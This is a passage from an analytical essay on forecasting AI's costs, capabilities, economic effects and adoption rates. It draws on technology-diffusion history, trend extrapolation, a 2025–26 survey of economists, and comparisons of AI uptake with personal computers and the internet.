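years. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.45, the peak comes after 6.6 years. Raising q to 0.90 brings it forward to 4.1 years. With the smaller rise, from 0.36 to 0.65, it moves from 7.6 years to 5.2. In both cases, a manufacturer that relied on the older products would have been preparing for a peak nearly two and a half years after it happened.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have made it easier for buyers to influence one another. They also cite other researchers who attribute the faster growth to rapidly falling prices. Nobody could have predicted either change from 1995 sales records. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption lags also shrank over a much longer period, so there is some reason to expect forecasts based on old cases to underestimate how fast new technology will spread.

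The outside view usually corrects excessive optimism, like that of Kahneman's committee about its own textbook, but someone forecasting a whole technology from history may be too cautious. Whether the outside view makes a forecast more or less conservative therefore depends on what the forecaster would have believed without it.

### How well trends predict

Forecasters who don't trust analogies can extend past trends instead, and the evidence for doing so is fairly good over short periods. In a roughly 20-year study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, 284 experts made more than 82,000 forecasts about topics such as economic growth and government spending. Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that simply extending the trend in each case did better than the experts.

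Kokotajlo's review mainly covers a later tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015 and asked thousands of volunteers about world events. An hour of training made people more accurate. Trained forecasters could tag their explanations with the principles they had used, and only looking for comparison classes was significantly associated with better forecasts. This is a correlation, and good forecasters may have been more likely to use such classes. Most of the questions also concerned events less than a year away. Kokotajlo notes that world events become much harder to predict five or ten years ahead, so the tournament is weak evidence about forecasts of advanced AI.

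*How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), by J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, is the main test of trend forecasts for technology. Farmer and Lafond used cost records for 53 technologies and assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a steady amount each year, plus or minus a random amount. They then made forecasts from earlier dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with what happened.

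In a simple version of their model, the surprises in different years are independent and have a standard deviation of K. If a forecaster estimates the trend from n past yearly changes and extends it T years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (T + T²/n)

The T in the brackets comes from new surprises, which add up over the years. The T²/n comes from a slight error in the estimated slope, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. With n = 5 and K = 0.1, the standard error five years ahead is about 0.32, so costs will typically be within a factor of 1.4 of the forecast. Twenty years ahead, the standard error is 1, or a factor of 2.7. Using 20 years of data instead of five would reduce that factor to 1.9. In Farmer and Lafond's full model, part of one year's surprise also carries over into the next, which makes the errors larger. That model described the errors of their test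 forecasts well.

The main advantage of this method is that it includes an estimate of the forecast's likely error, which most forecasts by analogy lack. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) found that forecasts of new products' sales rarely include even a simple range. However, the formula assumes that the underlying trend stays the same.

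In a 2021 study, Meng and colleagues compared experts' earlier predictions of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019 with the predictions of two trend models. One model assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The other, known as Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The trend models did better overall, but every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies, probably because new government policies and growing markets sped it up. Forecasts of consumer electronics that relied on the past also underestimated progress.

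Trends sometimes break. For *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for such breaks and measured each by how many years the same advance would have taken at the old rate. It found ten events that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. One of the ten was the first nuclear weapon, which released far more energy for its weight than any earlier explosive.

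This shows that very large breaks happen, but the researchers deliberately looked for technologies where people suspected a jump, so a forecaster can't use their count to estimate what share of technologies have one. The size of a jump also depends on which measure of progress the forecaster chooses. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram but a much smaller one in the cost of destroying a city, since air forces could already do that with thousands of ordinary bombs.

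### Trends in AI itself

A forecast made a few years ago of how fast AI would get cheaper can now be checked. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year for the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

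Roodman and Bye compare the fall in AI's price with price declines in four earlier technologies. On a logarithmic scale, the price of DNA sequencing fell a quarter as fast as AI's, computing a sixth as fast, and lithium batteries an eighteenth as fast. The price of electricity fell a fifty-fourth as fast over the century to 1973, so AI's price falls by about the same percentage in a week as electricity's did in a typical year.

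A forecaster who averaged those four rates would have expected AI's price to fall by about 27% a year. Using only the fastest, DNA sequencing, would have given 47%, but the actual fall was 92%. After two years, a task that originally cost one dollar would have cost 53 cents on the first forecast and 28 cents on the second, but it cost about 0.6 cents. Averaging several cases helped with consumer electronics because some forecasts were too high and others too low. Here all four rates were too low, so the average was less accurate than the fastest rate alone.

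AI's own record was a better guide, though that depended on which part of it the forecaster used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that prices were falling 5- to 10-fold a year. It cites earlier work that put the yearly fall at 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Another group had found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

The price of matching a given model score also falls more slowly over time. Roodman and Bye find that it falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Extending the initial rate for two years would predict a fall of about 5,600-fold. If the rate slows steadily from the higher figure to the lower one, the actual fall is closer to 350-fold.

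Readers of the article pointed out two reasons why the figures may not reflect the full cost of using AI. AI companies have been losing money, so investors are paying part of the price. A business that wants finished work also has to pay for failed attempts and for someone to check the results, and these costs may fall much more slowly than the price of answering a test question.

Measures of what AI can do have also departed from their earlier trends. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. It originally found that this length doubled every seven months. According to the forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's newer estimates for models released in 2024 and 2025 gave a doubling about every 3.5 months. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would reach 11-hour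 tasks after two years at the old rate and tasks of more than 100 hours at the new one.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar change in an index that combines many tests. The best score on the index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, tests which kinds of curve best predict results they were not fitted to. A single straight line did poorly on three of four measures. The best fit used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

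That result partly settles the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson about whether to extrapolate or to think about how AI works. Extrapolation predicted well once forecasters had divided the models by how they worked. But before the first reasoning models came out, forecasters had no second group to fit a line to, and only thinking about how AI works could have given them reason to expect one.

### The break of 2026

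The sharpest recent break is in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its developers train it further for particular uses. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on its own computer code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures are logarithms of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. The logarithm fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 14% a year afterwards.

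In the nine months after the break, OpenAI's models made about as much progress as they would have made in five years at the old rate. That is far less than the century or more of progress that AI Impacts required for its ten largest cases. The comparison is loose, though, because AI Impacts counted sudden jumps and this is a change in the rate of progress.

How long the new speed will last depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from two years of delayed research at once. If so, the recent rate partly reflects catching up, and the average over the whole period, a little under 0.05 a year, would be a better guide. A forecaster could reasonably expect the logarithm to fall by 0.02, 0.05 or 0.16 in the coming year, depending on which part of the short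 record they consider most relevant. Choosing a period is difficult in much the same way as choosing between rail projects and tunnels as a reference class.

The measurements may also be flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. Thirteen models are also very few for estimating two slopes and the date when the slope changed.

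Even a reliable trend in loss would leave out much of what people want to know. OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A forecaster who watched only this measure would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, while models were in fact improving quickly through reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, models practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and made the same general point, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

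In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, when loss broke from its trend but two broader indices of capability did not. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. So a forecaster could predict next year's loss exactly and still not know what the model will be able to do.

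### What carries over to AI

The tests on consumer electronics are most relevant to forecasts of how quickly people will start using a particular AI product. A company planning to sell a household AI assistant could take p and q from five or six earlier products, preferably recent ones, but should still expect large errors. It would also have to estimate the size of the market, which Goodwin and colleagues treated as known. Market size is easier to estimate for televisions than for AI, because a household buys one or two televisions and keeps them for years, while a company might use one AI agent or 10,000 and might cancel them all next month.

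The Bass model also counts purchases, which are a poor measure of how much work has changed. A family can watch a new television the day it arrives, but a manufacturer that buys AI purchasing agents may need years to change its contracts and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The history of electric motors is a better source for forecasting how long those changes take. We can't conclude from the rising value of q that factories and hospitals will reorganise faster than they used to.

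Trends are useful for forecasting AI's price and test scores, at least over a year or two. Farmer and Lafond's formula shows why a short record makes long forecasts unreliable even if the underlying trend stays the same, and AI's trends have changed several times since 2022. Still, a forecaster who expected them to continue would have been much closer than one who expected AI to improve at the rate of earlier technologies. Deployment also depends on more than price and capability. A hospital that doesn't trust an AI system to check prescriptions won't use it just because the cost has fallen from a cent to a hundredth of a cent.

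The conflict study is closer to a behaviour forecast, since its experts predicted what people would decide to do. They did best when they had lived through several similar disputes. Many people have now experienced AI agents making mistakes or breaking rules, but nobody has experience of a system more capable than everyone who supervises it. The experts also chose from a short list of outcomes that Green and Armstrong had prepared, one of which always matched, or came closest to, what happened. With advanced AI, the important outcome may be one that nobody has listed. None of these tests measures how well analogies predict an unlisted outcome or a catastrophe that has never happened before.

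Developers could use role-playing, rather than precedents, to forecast how an existing agent will behave. For example, the developers of a purchasing agent can give it a budget, a deadline and a supplier who offers a large discount for ignoring the company's rules, then watch what it does. They can repeat this thousands of times with small changes, which would be impossible with students playing the role. The results would be direct evidence about that agent, provided it behaves the same way when real money is involved.

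## What economists and forecasters infer from past technologies

A forecast of AI's effect on the economy combines guesses about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by asking economists and others how capable AI would be by the end of 2030, and then what would happen to the American economy if AI became that capable. Most of the economists expected large advances in AI but fairly ordinary economic growth, and they often cited earlier technologies to explain why.

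### The survey and its three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours to complete. The sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. Karger and colleagues had invited 4,866 experts, so only about 2.5% of them are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a list of famous economists that included Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference, but people willing to spend eight hours on forecasts about AI may differ from their colleagues in ways that weighting can't correct.

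The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI can do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Research | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Runs laboratories with human assistants and improves existing technologies | Does years of research in months or days |
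| Robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, slower than most people | Load them in any American home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. The other groups gave similar answers, and superforecasters were the most sceptical, at 55%. All respondents had just read how an earlier panel of experts answered a similar question. That panel's average for the moderate scenario was 47.9%, so some of the agreement may come from respondents staying close to that figure.

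Each scenario describes only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how much laws, habits and the work of reorganising companies would delay its use. The next table gives the economists' median forecasts. Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, and the growth rates are yearly averages over five years.

| | Recent figure | Overall forecast | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
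|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth, 2025–2029 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| TFP growth, 2045–2049 | | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Participation, start of 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Participation, start of 2050 | | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

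It seems odd to expect AI that can do a week's programming and also expect growth to rise from 2.4% to 2.5%. But the forecasts are consistent with each other. Weighting the economists' growth forecast for each scenario by its probability gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

The overall forecast is low because the economists expect even rapid progress to add only about a percentage point to growth. If they had given the rapid scenario a 50% chance instead of 14%, the same calculation would give about 2.8%.

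The overall forecast also includes factors unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population and lower immigration, which many economists expect to slow growth. A fairer measure of what they expect from AI is the gap between 2.5% and the 2.0% they forecast if AI progress is slow. The economists in the survey were relatively optimistic, since eight of nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues looked at from government agencies, banks and other bodies put growth for 2025–2029 at around 2%.

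### Electricity, cars and personal computers

The economists' most common reason for expecting powerful AI to do so little for growth was that it would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers had all taken decades to raise productivity measurably.

Several economists started from the historical record and adjusted their forecasts for AI. One wrote that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster. He or she still expected regulation and the need to change how organisations work to slow it. Another put the usual delay at two to four decades and thought AI would take less time because most companies can rent it over the internet without building anything. These adjustments are close to Flyvbjerg's procedure, although neither economist gave a rule for their size.

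One economist used the J-curve to forecast TFP growth, which has historically been about 45% of the growth in output per hour. The economist lowered the ratio to 40% for the years before 2030, expecting official figures to understate TFP, and raised it to 50% for 2050, expecting them to overstate it. Others expected something like the late 1990s, when information technology raised TFP growth by about 0.65 percentage points for a few years before the effect faded. The median forecasts imply TFP growth about 0.2 points above the recent figure by 2030 and 0.5 points above it by 2050.

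Some economists expected modest TFP growth for a different reason. Companies are spending enormous sums on data centres and power plants, and output that comes from this extra capital doesn't raise TFP. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to make the country much richer while raising TFP only slightly.

Slow diffusion explains the forecasts for 2030 better than it explains those for 2050. In David's history of electricity, factory productivity surged about 40 years after the first American power station opened. If AI spreads faster than electricity did, as several economists expect, its productivity surge should arrive by around 2050. The forecasts hardly show one, even in the rapid scenario, where TFP grows 2.5% a year in the late 2040s.

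The surge could also fall between the two periods the survey asked about, 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. One economist wrote that if companies adopted AI mainly between 2040 and 2045, growth in the following five years could be much lower than if they adopted it later. Another thought AI's effect would be mostly complete by then and that the scenarios would look much alike. Karger and colleagues interpolated linearly between the two periods. On that assumption, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger under rapid progress than in the overall forecast, but a boom in the 2030s would make the difference much greater.

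### A scenario with no precedent

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts stay within the range of past American growth. The 3.5% they forecast is lower than the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973. The AI experts' median forecast for the late 2040s was 5.3%, a rate that would double the economy in about 13 years. No group's median was close to the 30% that Davidson considered plausible.

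The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, reports that a number of economists doubted growth above 10% because no developed economy has ever sustained it. That base rate is a sound guide if AI resembles earlier technologies, but the survey's rapid scenario describes machines that do most mental and physical work better than people and cost no more, which no earlier technology did. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past because the survey showed graphs of historical data next to the questions.

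The medians also hide a lot of uncertainty. Each economist gave a low and a high estimate of growth, with a 10% chance of a result below the low one and a 10% chance of a result above the high one. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median low estimate was 1% a year and the median high estimate was 7%. Some individual answers were far more extreme. One economist, who put at least a 10% chance on a catastrophe by 2050, entered 20% as the high estimate and −100% as the low estimate, meaning that the economy would cease to exist. The median low estimate would have been the same if that economist had entered zero instead of −100%.

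Under rapid progress, the economists expect labour force participation to fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55% in 2050, a drop of 7 percentage points. They expect a drop of 2.8 points even if progress is slow, mostly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 points equal about 11 million people at today's adult population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. Participation could also fall without people losing their jobs against their will. Several respondents thought AI might make people rich enough to stop working, and a few thought it might raise participation by extending healthy life enough that people retire later.

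### What the economists disagree about

Economists can disagree about growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement is about AI itself. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite.

They combined all the economists' forecasts into a single distribution and divided its variance into four parts. The table shows the result for GDP growth in 2025–2029.

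| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. The rest comes from disagreement between economists, nearly all of it about the effects of AI. For participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about the scenario accounts for 0.2%.

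The method could have given the opposite result. Karger and colleagues describe two imaginary forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. They broadly agree about the economic effects, and in the calculation their disagreement about which scenario will happen contributes 11% of the variance, compared with 3% for their disagreement about effects.

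The real economists got such a low figure partly because they agree that the scenario matters little. Their probabilities for rapid progress typically differ by about 10 percentage points, and rapid progress raises their growth forecasts by about one point. Multiplying the two gives a difference of 0.1 points in expected growth. The standard deviation of the whole distribution is about 1.5 points, so the share of the variance is roughly

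(0.1 / 1.5)² ≈ 0.4%

This is close to the reported 0.3%. If the economists had believed that rapid progress would raise growth to 30%, the same differences in probability would have changed their forecasts by nearly three percentage points. So the result does not show that AI progress is unimportant to the wider debate. Someone who expects explosive growth and an economist who expects 3.5% may disagree about both how likely rapid progress is and how much it would raise growth.

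People given the same scenario may also imagine different AI, with one person picturing AI that just qualifies as rapid and another picturing something far more capable. The calculation would count this disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small because the written answers described fairly similar AI, usually with faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

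A later survey also suggests that changes in views about AI have little effect on economists' growth forecasts. In February 2026 another group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5%. The two groups contained different people, so the results don't prove that anyone changed their view of AI without changing their growth forecast.

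### A forecast built from tasks

Economists can also forecast AI's effects without choosing a historical comparison. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from the tasks people do at work. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain depends on the share of tasks AI affects and the average cost saving on each.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, sets out the calculation and criticises it. The steps are:

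1. Language models could help with tasks that account for about 20% of American wages.
2. It would be worth the cost of automating about 23% of those, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by about 30%.
4. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total saving on them is about 15%.

Multiplying the share of tasks by the saving gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

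This is the gain over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. Erdil gets 0.8% by treating a 15% fall in cost as a 17.6% rise in productivity, since 1/0.85 is about 1.176. Either figure is tiny compared with the growth Davidson discussed.

Only the 23% comes from an earlier technology. Researchers had estimated it for computer vision, which lets software recognise what is in an image, and Acemoglu applied it to language models. The 20% comes from people who judged which tasks a language model, or software built on one, could do in half the time or less. The remaining figures are the savings from AI at particular tasks and labour's share of costs, so the calculation doesn't use the history of electric motors.

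The borrowed 23% has a large effect on the result. If automating every suitable task were worth the cost, the gain would be 3% over ten years instead of 0.7%. The 23% figure should also rise as AI gets cheaper. Suppose checking an invoice costs a company one dollar with a clerk and two dollars with AI. Automation isn't worthwhile at those prices, but after a year of the price declines that Roodman and Bye measured, the AI would cost about 15 cents. The saving would still depend on how often someone had to correct its mistakes.

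Other economists have used similar estimates of which tasks AI can do and reached much higher figures. Karger and colleagues cite Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of a TFP gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure. Forecasters who break work into tasks don't have to argue about whether AI is like electricity, but they still have to decide which evidence to use for each step.

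Erdil's main objection is to the list of tasks. He accepts the result as a reasonable estimate for somewhat better versions of current language models. But he expects AI to learn many tasks over ten years that it can't do at all now, and the calculation leaves these out. This criticism applies less to the economists in the survey, because in the rapid scenario they had to assume that AI could do nearly everything. Their forecasts were low because they doubted how the economy would respond.

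### Earlier forecasts of what AI could do

Erdil supports his objection with earlier forecasts that went wrong. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the previous 20 years. At that rate, he concluded, the rest would take a century or longer. For example, if an expert answered one-tenth, the other nine-tenths would take 180 more years.

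This method assumes that experts can judge how much of the distance they have covered and that progress will continue at the same speed. Progress since 2012 has been much faster than the forecast implied. AI models now write software, and by late 2026 they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They still can't do everything a person can, especially manual work, so the forecast has not strictly failed. But few people would now estimate the remaining distance from the pace of AI research between 1992 and 2012. Hanson's extrapolation of economic growth had implied much faster change, so his forecast depended on which record he extrapolated.

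Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made a different mistake in their 2013 study of which jobs computers could take over. They wrote that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer being able to write rules for every situation, so they expected computers to do best at problems with clear, measurable criteria for success. Their description fit most software at the time, but deep learning then produced systems that learn patterns from data, so nobody has to write down the rules for summarising a letter or translating a joke.

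Clear criteria turned out to matter instead because they make reinforcement learning easier, which helps explain why AI has advanced so far in mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line. Frey and Osborne were therefore partly right about which tasks would suit computers, although their explanation failed. A forecaster who relied on it would not have predicted that AI could also do many tasks for which nobody can specify the right answer, such as writing a short story.

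Economists later described AI as a cheap source of predictions. That description fit the systems of the mid-2010s, which learned from labelled examples to predict things such as whether a photograph contained a tumour. Erdil argues that it too became outdated once AI could generate text and images. It still holds in a narrow sense, because language models learn by predicting the next piece of text. But someone who knew only that predictions would become cheaper would have had trouble guessing that AI would soon write computer programs.

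Erdil also reproduces a table of things AI could and couldn't do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table did not include answering questions, understanding written passages, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which seemed central by 2025. These forecasters all used the AI of their own time as the reference class for later AI. They expected AI to get better at familiar tasks and then spread to similar ones, but it went on to do things that did not seem similar.

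Erdil chose these examples to illustrate a failure of extrapolation, so they aren't a fair test of it. He agrees that extending past trends often works better for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, which fits the good record of short-term trend forecasts. The examples are stronger evidence against using a list of AI's current abilities to predict what it will be unable to do in ten years.

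### Using the brain as a precedent

For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible and roughly what they require. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used this approach to predict human-level AI in 2029. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and assumed that computers would keep getting faster at their usual rate.

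Erdil's version starts with the brain's computing speed, which he puts at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning to think like an adult takes about 10²⁴ operations. Around 2023, developers began using more than that to train a single model, and for most tasks they also have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. Erdil concludes that they still lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

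Evolution found such a method. Erdil estimates that its search used at most the equivalent of 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers have so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. He doesn't know how much searching people will need, so he treats every tenfold increase between those figures as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. He expects total computing to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which is three tenfold increases. From a starting point of 10³⁰, 15 increases remain, so the chance of success is

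3 / 15 = 20%

Erdil halves this to allow for mistakes in the model and gets 10%. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse learning method by using more computing power and data than a person does.

The main attraction of this calculation is that it doesn't depend on what AI could do in 2025. But it assumes that each tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, which nobody knows. That choice is arbitrary, much like Freitas-Groff's starting distributions. Starting from 10²⁶ gives 3/19, or about 16%, so uncertainty about past computing matters less than that assumption. The brain is also a single case. It shows that a machine made of ordinary matter can do these tasks, but not how often engineers manage to copy something that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce.

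### Which forecasts can be scored

Most of the errors Erdil describes show that people underestimated what AI would learn to do, but not that they underestimated its effect on the economy. An economist in 2013 could have been completely wrong about translation software and still have been right that productivity would grow slowly over the next decade.

Capability forecasts are easier to score than economic ones because researchers can test an AI system on the task itself, while economic effects are hard to isolate. Karger and colleagues describe an American study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it wasn't closely linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

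The survey's capability scenarios are already partly out of date. In late 2026, AI could often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and its mathematical proofs went well beyond the research in the slow scenario for 2030. Robots had made less progress, so a panel judging AI as a whole could still disagree about which scenario was closest. But the 38.6% probability the economists gave to slow progress now looks too high for mental work. This is little evidence against their forecast of 2.5% growth, since they expected only 2.6% with moderate progress.

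Many of the best-known forecasts will have to wait longer for an answer.

| Forecast | Subject | When the answer will be known |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: human-level AI in 2029 | Capability | 2029 |
| Erdil: at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 | Capability | 2030 |
| Economists in the survey: growth of 2.5% a year and participation of 61% | Economic effect | 2030 |
| Anthropic's Dario Amodei: unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years of 2025 | Economic effect | 2030 |
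| Acemoglu: a 0.7% gain in ten years | Economic effect | Mid-2030s |
| Economists in the survey: growth and participation in the late 2040s | Economic effect | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical groups: risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Both | 2100, unless a catastrophe comes first |

The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 5%, or 6% under rapid progress. If progress is rapid and unemployment reaches 10%, they and Amodei can't both be right. Acemoglu's forecast will be much harder to check. By the mid-2030s statisticians will know how fast productivity grew, but they will have to estimate how fast it would have grown without AI, and routine revisions to the data could easily be larger than the 0.7% he forecast.

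Narayanan and Kapoor's point that probabilities are hard to score applies here too. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2030, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance may have been right, and so may one who gave it 1%.

The scenario forecasts also can't all be checked, because only one scenario will happen. If AI progress up to 2030 is moderate, nobody will learn whether rapid progress would have raised growth to 3.3% or to 30%. Comparisons with electricity and comparisons with a new supply of workers disagree most on this question.

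## Whether AI is spreading as earlier technologies did

Economists who expect AI to add little to growth often cite how slowly earlier technologies spread. Whether AI is spreading faster depends on whether a forecaster counts the people or firms that use it, the amount of work they use it for, or the extra output that results. A law firm whose 50 lawyers each ask a chatbot one question a week has 50 AI users, but they use AI in only a tiny fraction of their working hours, and the firm probably handles no more cases than before.

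AI has gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Its measured effect on output is still small, as the effects of electricity and computers were in their early years.

### The personal computer and the internet

American government surveys began asking about computers in 1984. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) put the same questions to more than 10,000 working-age adults, but asked about generative AI (AI that creates text, images, audio or video on request) instead of computers. They counted the years since each technology's first mass-market product, which they took to be the IBM PC (1981) for computers, the opening to commercial traffic (1995) for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT (November 2022) for AI.

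| Technology | Years since launch | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 3 | 20% |
| Personal computer | 22 | 70% |
| Internet | 2 | 20% |
| Internet | 7 | 60% |
| Generative AI | 2 | 40% |
| Generative AI | 3.5 | 62% |

The last figure, for the second quarter of 2026, comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. This series has higher figures for 2024 than the original paper, so measuring growth within the series is safer. In the series, use rose from 46.3% at the end of 2024 to 61.8% eighteen months later.

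Generative AI's lead over the PC was smaller at work. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, about 27% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out. Most of AI's lead came from use outside work, where 34% of adults used it, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* put use at work at 45.2% by the second quarter of 2026. Gallup also found a rise, but Hartley and colleagues found a recent fall, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

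The workplace comparison also depends heavily on the starting year. Bick and colleagues count computers from the release of the IBM PC in 1981, noting that it was the first computer to sell more than a million units. They chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 all came out earlier, in 1977. Counting from then, computers took seven years to reach a quarter of workers, and AI looks more than three times as fast. AI's starting date is debatable too. OpenAI first let outside developers use GPT-3 in 2020, and counting from then, AI took about four years to reach a quarter of workers, slightly longer than computers took from 1981.

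The result for overall use is more robust. Even if we count from 2020, AI reached 62% of working-age adults in about six years, while the internet took seven years to reach 60% of the population.

Price accounts for some of this speed. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive computer, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. People will try something free that they would not have paid for, so equal numbers of users do not imply equal benefits. Younger, better educated and better paid workers were early to take up both technologies. The similarity does not extend to office staff, since secretaries were among the first to use computers but clerical workers have used AI less than their tasks would suggest.

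### American and British firms

Employees can use chatbots without telling anyone, whereas machinists could not bring their own electric motors to the factory. In Britain, 55% of employees said in mid-2026 that they used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that the share jumped to 17.3%. Under the old wording, it had been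 rising by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, so nearly all of the seven-point jump came from the new question.

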